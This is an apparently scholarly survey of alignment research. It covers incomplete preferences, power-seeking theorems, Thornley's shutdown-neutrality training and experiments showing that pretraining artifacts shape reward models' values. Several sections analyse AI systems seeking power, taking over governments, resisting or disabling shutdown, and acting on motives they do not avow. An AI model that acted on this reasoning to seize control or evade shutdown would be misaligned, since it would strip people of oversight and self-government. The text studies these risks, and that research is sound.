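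In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue against incomplete preferences, claiming that agents with such preferences will choose strategies that are plainly worse than others available to them. Petersen (2023) disputes this claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and presents theorems to the contrary. Petersen is interested partly because some designs for AI systems that accept being shut down rely on incomplete preferences. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

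An agent that follows Thornley's policy retains some freedom and doesn't end up with complete preferences, even though each choice restricts the next. The policy allows the society to move from (10, 10) to (17, 5) and then to (8, 11), which isn't determinately worse than either earlier option. No fixed weight would justify both moves, since the first requires a weight on the first value of at least 0.42 and the second requires one of at most 0.4.

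The policy is harder to follow for a whole society than for a single agent. It requires a record of every option turned down, and each new government or AI system has to respect the choices of earlier ones. A new system that has a record only of the society's current position, (17, 5), would have no reason to reject a move to (9, 9).

Foresight is also harder to guarantee. Suppose the society moves to (17, 5) and expects to stay there, but a shortage then forces it to choose between (9, 9) and (8, 8). Both are determinately worse than (10, 10), so the policy permits neither. Thornley would blame the loss on the society's ignorance, not its preferences. That answers the question of whether incomplete preferences are irrational, but the society is still worse off.

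Gambles create a further difficulty. Suppose the society can exchange (10, 10) for a fair coin toss between (17, 5) and (5, 17). The toss has an expected score of 11 at every admissible weight, so it seems determinately better than (10, 10). The society would therefore have a clear reason to take the gamble, even though neither result would leave it determinately better off.

This violates a principle that Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls *Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that when enough options are unranked, Negative Dominance conflicts with *Independence*, a standard axiom under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which is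 preferable. Complete preferences can satisfy both. A designer who wants an AI to leave unranked the options that human values leave unranked therefore has to decide which of the two principles the AI will violate.

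## Whether agents seek power where their final values are indifferent

A society whose values don't rank Stewardship against Self-Rule may not mind which one an AI system picks, but it would strongly object if the system took over the government to make the choice. A common worry is that an AI would do something like this by default when its final goals don't settle what to do, because money and control are useful for most goals.

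Human values may favor no option while the AI still has a preference, or the AI's own final goals may favor no option. The worry about power-seeking is much better founded in the first case.

### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that very different final goals call for many of the same means. For example, Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a robot needs to survive whether its job is to fetch coffee or make paperclips. Other such means include resources, information, better reasoning, and keeping one's final goals from changing. Tarsney thinks many, if not all, of these means are forms of power.

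Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that achieving certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, raises an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue these instrumental goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A *policy* gives an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more total reward. In this total, a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

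In the smallest example, an agent can go left to outcome A and stay there forever, or go right to a junction, from which it can go on to B, C or D and stay there. Suppose that every reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the agent is patient, with γ close to 1. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Going left is optimal only if A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. If A is being switched off, those are the reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal.

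The share of reward functions that favor going right depends on how patient the agent is. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0 compares only the reward at A with the reward at the junction, and each is higher half the time. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the share is ½ + γ/4.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there, scaled to a single step. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, A has a power of 0.5 and the junction has a power of 0.75, because the best of three random rewards averages 0.75. The general theorem doesn't require independent draws. It covers all the ways of shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the states. If one action gives the agent a copy of every option another action does, with the states relabeled, plus further options, then the first action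 is better under at least as many shuffles as the second.

### What indifference does to the result

Now give every state the same reward, *c*. The agent collects *c* at each step whatever it does, for a total of:

*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − γ)

If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, every policy is optimal and it has no reason to go right. Control over an outcome is useful only to an agent that cares which outcome occurs. Tarsney excludes this case from his theorems, arguing that a system with such values effectively has no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. So an AI that is exactly indifferent between Stewardship and Self-Rule has no reason of its own to control which one a society adopts.

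Partial indifference weakens the result too. If the agent doesn't care which of B, C and D it gets, the three count as one outcome, and the share that favors going right falls to a half. Or suppose that three of the four outcomes are perfect and one, equally likely to be any of them, is worthless. Going right is then strictly better only if A is the worthless one, which is true in a quarter of cases. In the rest, both directions lead to something perfect, so an agent that breaks ties by tossing a coin would go right five times in eight overall.

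Even very weak preferences restore the full effect. If the rewards range only from 0 to 0.001, going right is still optimal for three quarters of reward functions, because only the order of the rewards matters. But the agent would give up less reward to go right, since the junction is worth on average only 0.00025 more per step than A, compared with 0.25 on the original scale. A nearly indifferent agent therefore takes power only if it loses almost no reward by doing so.

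An unfinished goal pushes an agent toward power more strongly than a finished one. Suppose the agent must choose a direction before it learns the rewards, like an AI preparing for a task its developers will specify next week. Going left has an expected value of 0.5 per step. Going right has an expected value of 0.75, because the agent will know which of the three options there is best by the time it has to pick one. Every such agent therefore goes right, and would give up some reward to do so.

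This advantage disappears if the agent will never learn the rewards, because B, C and D then each have an expected reward of 0.5, the same as A. If a question has no correct answer, waiting won't reveal one. An AI might still expect later reflection, by itself or by people, to settle the question, and keep options open until then. That motive could be benign, since the AI can leave an option open for people without taking it away from them.

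### When people have no verdict and the AI has a preference

An AI that weights welfare at 0.5, which the society's values permit, scores Stewardship with the cure at 5.1 and Self-Rule at 5.0. If the society would otherwise toss a coin between them, the AI expects 5.05, and it could guarantee 5.1 by taking control. But taking control would reduce people's self-government. At this weight, losing 0.1 points of self-government cancels the 0.05 gain, and an AI takeover would surely cause a larger loss.

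An AI that counts only welfare expects a guaranteed 7.2 if it takes control and an average of 5.6 if it doesn't, so by its own count it gains 1.6 points and loses nothing by taking control. Both AIs have a preference where human values don't settle the question, but only the second has a reason to take over. Its mistake is to give no weight to people's control over their own affairs, even though human values do settle that this control matters.

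This comparison is less reassuring if one takeover would decide a million such questions, because the small gains add up and the effort and risk of the takeover may not grow as fast.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about people. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims that need separate arguments: that power would be useful for many goals, and that agents with those goals are likely to pursue it. The case for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

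Thorstad grants that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to seize the world's tea plantations. Before an AI would choose to disempower humans, it would have to give far too little weight to that harm, or value something else so much that the achievable gains outweigh it. He doubts that training will produce either. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real opportunity, and incidents with real agents are more direct evidence.

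He also objects that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that its definition of "power" includes being well placed to save the whales. An agent can seek that kind of power for everyone's benefit.

His most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could reach elsewhere. By the theorem's way of counting, most reward functions then favor entering Dreamland, so developers could make AIs safe by telling them about it, which nobody believes. The natural reply is that an agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike, but this gives up the counting argument, because we can then no longer predict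 what the agent will do from the number of states.

This seems right, and it is the same effect we saw with the agent that doesn't care which of B, C and D it gets. We have to count outcomes that the agent values differently, and we can't do that without knowing something about its values.

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a value function that favors robbery, but he was never at much risk of acquiring it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffles that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

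Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, suggest a way to apply the argument about shuffles to trained systems. They consider an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that led to optimal behavior in training. If a reward function favors shutting down, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for some state the agent can keep returning to gives another reward function that fits the training equally well. If the agent is patient enough, this new function favors carrying on. With nine such states, each reward function that favors shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so the chance of shutdown is at most one in ten.

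In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad disputes the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because none appeared in its training. Today's systems learn general features of situations, such as whether they involve theft, and apply what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly.

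The strength of this reply depends on the question the AI faces. Human feedback may give an AI little guidance on whether to weight welfare at 0.4 or 0.6, so a nearly random draw is a reasonable guess at what training produces. But human values are clear on whether to overthrow a government to get one's preferred weight, and training can include plenty of examples. The indeterminacy of human values will probably make some of an AI's preferences arbitrary, but it doesn't make the AI's attitude to seizing power arbitrary.

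Thorstad's optimism relies on AIs caring about what they have learned. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals. An AI could understand that people object to a takeover and still give the objection no weight. Tarsney counts the thesis among the premises of the case for catastrophe, but he doesn't defend it, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

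### How much power-seeking predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but, according to Tarsney, doesn't count seeking power among them. Gallow warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is trivially useful.

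According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that under a few constraints on what an AI might desire, there are very few convergent goals. Superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering humanity could close some options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that tends to keep an option open also won't necessarily guard it against every possible threat, which is the behavior that would make people dangerous obstacles.

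Tarsney replies that the thesis contains a "non-trivial grain of truth". He describes a position in terms of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about from there. He considers an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals except that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even run some risk to get there.

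Most real choices close some options and open others, and Tarsney proves a negative result about such choices. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent could be in either of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance. The table gives the expected value of each position for two agents, counting an outcome as 1 if it satisfies the agent and 0 if it doesn't.

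| Agent | Can rule one out | Can boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily satisfied agent prefers the first position and the demanding agent prefers the second, so no ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices. Tarsney shows that every complete ranking of positions by power fails in this way unless we know something about the agents' goals.

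An AI whose values leave most questions open is more like the easily satisfied agent. It has reason to prevent the few outcomes it rejects but little reason to control anything else. How dangerous it is depends on whether people are likely to bring about one of those outcomes.

Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive for almost any goal, unless the agent already expects things to go very well or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. The thesis may have little predictive value in a world with many powerful actors, where bids for power are risky. He adds that the exact odds hardly matter for safety, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

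He also notes that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each of them can get any toppings. They compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. If a society were exactly indifferent between two constitutions, an AI with a preference could suggest one. It would meet resistance if the people disagreed, or if they regarded the two as on a par and wanted to commit to one themselves. In those cases human values also don't settle which constitution is better, but the AI has a reason to want people out of the way because it prefers one.

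### Leaving out a preference on purpose

Exact indifference removes the drive to power, so a designer might try to make an AI indifferent to being shut down. One early proposal adds a varying correction to the AI's utility, so that the expected utility of carrying on always equals that of shutting down. Without a fresh correction, the AI will prefer to carry on if it finds a way to achieve slightly more by doing so.

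A lack of preference between two options can persist even when one of them improves. Chang's diner, for example, may still not prefer the apple pie to the sorbet after whipped cream is added to the pie. Elliott Thornley proposes training AIs to lack preferences in this way about how long they run, so that they neither resist shutdown nor seek it. In 2024 he proved, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, that an agent will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what would happen without the press, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers shutdown.

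*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) sets out the condition that an agent has preferences between many pairs of possible histories of the same length, but lacks a preference between any two of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent that always chooses X over Y prefers X, and one that sometimes chooses each lacks a preference. From this condition and some further assumptions, Thornley derives *Neutrality*, the property that the agent never makes a sacrifice to change how likely it is to run for longer.

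In one test question, an AI drafting a mayor's speech can spend some time making a late shutdown more likely, but the speech will be worse as a result.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to run longer | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An AI that maximizes its expected score accepts a worse speech in order to influence when it is shut down. A neutral AI doesn't try to influence this, because its speech would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing she does can affect when she will die.

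To train this, developers have an agent repeat the same task many times without any memory of its earlier choices. Each time it collects a coin, the reward is:

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is the number of times the agent has chosen this length before, *k* is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and a λ of 0.9, choosing the same length on the second run as on the first multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't remember what it chose, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

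Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), found that this worked for very simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues then tested neural networks on 200 grids unlike those in training. These agents chose fairly randomly between lengths, whereas ordinary agents showed no randomness. The agents that chose randomly also collected a larger share of what was available in the time they had, about 74% compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents, perhaps because random choice kept them from memorizing the training grids.

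A fuller version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also covers two small language models trained on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about completing a task in a shorter or longer run. None of those questions involved a gamble over shutdown times. The last two columns show results on 500 questions that did involve such a gamble, like the one about the speech.

| Model | Average chance of choosing the longer run | Average chance of paying to run longer | Questions where paying was the likelier answer |
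|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 99.5% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 48.7% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 78.9% | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 50.2% | 23% | 0% |

The change carried over to a kind of question the models hadn't trained on, which is encouraging. But Neutrality requires an agent never to pay, and these models still gave paying an average probability of 23% or 30%. They were also choosing from a list of options, with no shutdown at stake.

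### Objections to the proposal

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad mainly objects that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose a grid lets an agent collect 2 coins in a short run, or 4 in a longer run if it first presses a button. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 3 on average. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary notion for this reason, but an agent that always wanted the longer run might resist shutdown.

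An agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths always gets at least half of what the better length offers. Losing half would still be a lot for a company that could sell an AI without this restriction.

Thorstad also questions whether the training is necessary. His dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it is no danger to him, and it will drop something it has found on a walk and would rather eat if he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous or because it cares about doing what people ask. Thornley's theorem leaves out this possibility because it assumes the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

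Treating a request as evidence works less well where human values don't settle the question. If people ask an AI to stop because they dislike the constitution it is introducing, and no constitution is the correct one, the request may give the AI no reason to change its mind. To stop, it would have to care about the request for its own sake. Thornley's proposal avoids this difficulty, because a neutral agent has no reason to give anything up to keep running, whatever it thinks of the people who want it to stop.

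The proposal covers only the length of a run. For any given length, the agent can still prefer more resources to fewer, so the argument from the junction applies as before. Neutrality also rules out resistance only when the agent would have to give up something it values. If it could disable the button without giving anything up, it might sometimes do so.

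## Experiments on what decides when human feedback does not

An AI can prefer Stewardship to Self-Rule even if human values don't rank them. That preference may come from a *training artifact*, a feature of a trained model that comes from its architecture, random seed, base model or data quirks and not from what people value. Researchers can test whether artifacts decide such cases by training several systems on the same feedback and checking whether they answer value questions differently.

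### Many models that fit the same data

Suppose a system has to learn how much weight to put on welfare, but in every training example welfare and self-government have the same score, *s*. Then:

value = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *s* = *s*

The weight cancels out, so a system gets every example right whatever weight it learns. When it first compares Stewardship with Self-Rule, it ranks Stewardship higher if its weight is above 0.5 and Self-Rule higher if its weight is below 0.5.

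In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process like this *underspecified*, meaning that it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which model it produces depends partly on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a type of model and training method to settle on some patterns over others that fit the data just as well. It can also depend on the *random seed*, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and other random choices in training.

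Misleading data cause a different problem from underspecification. Doctors sometimes mark the skin around lesions they judge to be cancerous, and one classifier came to rely heavily on the ink. The ink did help to predict the diagnoses in the training data, so any well-trained model should learn to rely on it. D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by checking whether models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, disagreed with each other. They found such disagreement in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

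### Agents that learn one of two goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that is a poor proxy for what they want.

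In the coin game, the designers knew what they wanted, but the training levels didn't show it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of those levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

A second experiment comes closer to a case with no right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether the color or the shape mattered, and choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

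The agent's apparent preference for color depended on which colors were compared. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on a simplified maze, changing only the random seed. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and the yellow line they were trained to find appears in both red and green. Some agents had probably learned to find it through the green channel and others through the red, since either worked in training.

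Some arbitrary preferences were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who tested a handful of agents would probably miss such a preference.

The choice of training objective matters too. Standard training maximizes average reward, so an agent loses little by failing on rare levels where two goals conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimizes the worst *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level. In the paper's theoretical model, goal misgeneralization can result from approximately maximizing average reward but not from approximately minimizing the worst regret. Regret-based methods were also more robust in grid-world tests, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. But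 calculating regret requires a reward that already separates the goals, so this method can't help designers who have no view on whether they want yellow things or lines.

### Love and freedom

Language models offer a more direct test because people can ask them about values. The main evidence comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from a huge quantity of text and training it further on comparisons between answers. The paper examines how much of the starting model's outlook survives this further training.

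Its method, *exhaustive token search*, relies on a language model having a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token as an answer. This identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues found that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their top scores to different words. The one built on Google's Gemma favored versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

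To test whether this pattern was general, they took ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small variations in wording. Scoring the whole vocabulary on every prompt would have taken too much computation, so they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary sorts words into *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

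Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't just favoring certain words regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

In both groups, communion words outnumbered agency words among the highest-scoring answers, though the base model affected the margin. In a search of the vocabulary the two groups share, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

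The results for the second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, were less clear. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The difference clearly reversed on the negative questions only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a general tendency to favor certain words than a difference in values.

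### How a base model breaks a tie

Christian and colleagues traced the agency and communion difference back to the language models themselves, including versions that had been through no training on instructions or preferences. To compare two models across a whole vocabulary, they scored each token by:

½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that Gemma gives the token as an answer, and *q* is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma answered "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 50%, the score would be 0.48. The first factor stops nonsense tokens from dominating the results. A token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama differs between the models by a larger ratio than "Freedom" does, but its score is only about 0.000003.

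On the "greatest thing" question, with small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. This is some evidence against the hope that such differences between base models will disappear as the models get larger.

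The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, lets the base model act as a tie-breaker. Under a standard idealization, a language model trained with this penalty ends up with the following odds of saying "love" rather than "freedom":

odds after training = odds before training × exp[β × (reward for "love" − reward for "freedom")]

The constant β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A model that was three times as likely to output "love" as the other answer before training is still three times as likely afterwards. So when human feedback is evenly balanced between two answers, the base model's odds determine which is more likely.

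If the reward model also started from the base model, the base model can influence the result a second time, because the two rewards may then differ for reasons unrelated to the feedback.

### How much feedback it takes

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same settings and preference data for both. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

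The feedback evidently moved the models toward each other. Between the first saved checkpoint and the last, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for words such as "families" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

More data brought them closer still. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took around 100,000 to mitigate the difference. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

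A striking gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of another developer's reward models after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings. Christian and colleagues say it would take more targeted experiments to find out whether it did.

These results are limited because the models trained for the study were small, the training runs tracked only agency and communion, and one-word answers can't show how a model would weigh love against freedom in a real decision. The study reports that earlier searches for longer answers gave similar results. The persistence of the effect still matters for the worsening argument, because a base model pushes everything built on it in the same direction, while reward models trained from different seeds may each have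 their own quirks. If thousands of products share a base model, one artifact could break the same tie in all of them.

### Honesty and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, study the common trade-off between being informative and being kind. Someone has baked a cake, and a person who thinks it deserves one star out of five has to comment on it. The language model chooses among eight replies, each a descriptive word or its negation. People who want to be both informative and kind often say something indirect, such as "not amazing".

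From many such choices, the researchers estimate how much weight a model places on three aims, using a formula developed to explain human politeness:

total value = ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation

Self-presentation means making the right impression, such as seeming both honest and considerate. The three weights play the same role as the weight on welfare in the constitution example, and human values may well leave some freedom in how to set them.

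Murthy and colleagues trained eight language models, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The weights the models put on values such as informativeness and self-presentation changed most in the first quarter of training. Models trained on the dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions put more weight on informativeness than those trained on the dataset that emphasizes harmlessness. But under either dataset, the Qwen models put more weight on informativeness than the Llama models, and the Llama models put more on self-presentation, so the feedback did not make the two base models converge.

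Training in this experiment lasted only one pass through the data, and the formula may not describe language models as well as it describes people. The experiment's agreement with the reward-model study is still informative because the two used different methods and value questions.

Base models also seem to matter more than seeds. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases in models and concluded that pretraining was the main cause and that training randomness added only a little variation. The evidence on algorithms is mixed. Murthy and colleagues found mostly minor differences between the two they tested. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, controlled which values the feedback favored by using synthetic data, and found that different algorithms led to different values even with the same data.

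### When examples fit two motives

In language models, as in the maze, researchers can create training examples that fit two values equally well and see which one the model adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on documents about their intended values before training them on examples of good behavior. For example, they train one model on documents that attribute its taste in cheese to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attribute the same taste to pro-American values. They then train both on identical examples of cheese preferences, and each model applies the value from its documents to other questions.

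*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this is. Its models assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. The researchers first trained one group of models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that spreads work fairly, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained both groups on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the motive missing from the model's documents. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the motive in their documents when the two motives conflicted.

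| Motive in the documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favor the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

When the examples didn't show which motive to act on, the documents the models had trained on earlier determined their behavior. But a small number of clear examples outweighed 190 million tokens of that earlier training. In conversation, models that had switched to pursuing profit still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking a model about its values wouldn't have revealed which motive it acted on.

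The training method could also override the documents. In a different model, Baines and colleagues replaced training on examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, models came to favor the cheaper crew by a small majority whether or not they had read about the charter, even though the rewarded answers fit both motives. Most of these results come from one seed and one simple setting.

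OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a similar fragility. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model trained on reasoning, and it didn't carry over to more realistic tests. Since only some artifacts last through later training, a developer can't know whether a particular one will without checking.

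### Missing data or missing values

These experiments support the claim that artifacts influence answers to value questions when the feedback doesn't settle them. It is less clear whether they are evidence about questions that human values themselves leave open. If an agent goes to the coin after training with 2% more informative levels, the original problem was a shortage of data. Llama and Gemma's differences over love and freedom may have had the same cause, because the two models converged when given enough comparisons.

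However, two models can also agree because they learned from the same raters. In the dispatch experiment, 164 examples pushed models toward profit or toward the charter, depending on which the researchers chose. If human values did not determine which motive was better, the examples would not have determined it either. The judgment of whoever wrote the examples would have replaced the earlier documents as the tie-breaker. That may be an improvement, since people can challenge a written example more easily than a network's starting weights.

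To separate missing data from missing values, researchers would need to know how people judge the same pairs. Suppose that people who have thought carefully about love and freedom split evenly. Reward models commonly learn from comparisons by the rule:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)])

With enough evenly split answers, the reward model gives both options equal scores. The trained language model then keeps the base model's odds of choosing each one. So in theory, more feedback can remove an artifact's influence when people lean one way, but not when they are evenly divided and the developer keeps the penalty for moving away from the base model.

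Even when an artifact does decide the answer, that answer may be acceptable. Love and freedom are both good answers to the question of what is greatest, and a model that is slightly blunter than another about a bad cake does little harm. Base models learn from human writing, so there is some reason to expect that their leanings will often fall within the range human values allow.

The reward models' highest-scoring answers are a reason not to rely on this. After training on the 77,000 comparisons, the Qwen-based model's top token was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a fragment of the legal disclaimers in software licenses. At the first saved checkpoint, its top tokens had been ordinary words such as "Learning" and "Giving". A chatbot would be unlikely to answer "ERCHANTABILITY", because the penalty keeps its writing close to the base model's. But a system that searched the whole vocabulary for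 the highest score would choose it, even though no admissible value function ranks it above love.

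## Experiments on how reward models score contested and unfamiliar responses

A reward model scores every response it receives, including those that people disagree about and those unlike anything in its training data. In experiments, reward models often score one response clearly higher than another even when people have no shared preference between them. If the scores were equal, the base model's odds would determine the choice between the responses, as with love and freedom.

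### From comparisons to a score

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the formula that turned evenly split votes on love and freedom into equal scores. Under this formula, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log(chance the model gave to the rater's choice). The best-fitting lead is log(80/20), or about 1.4, if 80 out of 100 raters choose A, and zero if 50 do.

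The formula doesn't account for why people voted as they did. If 100 people find two responses equally good and choose at random, about 50 will choose A. If half of them love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite, 50 will again choose A. The reward model gets the same signal in both cases, even though half the people lose out only in the second. Developers also often keep only the majority's choice, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

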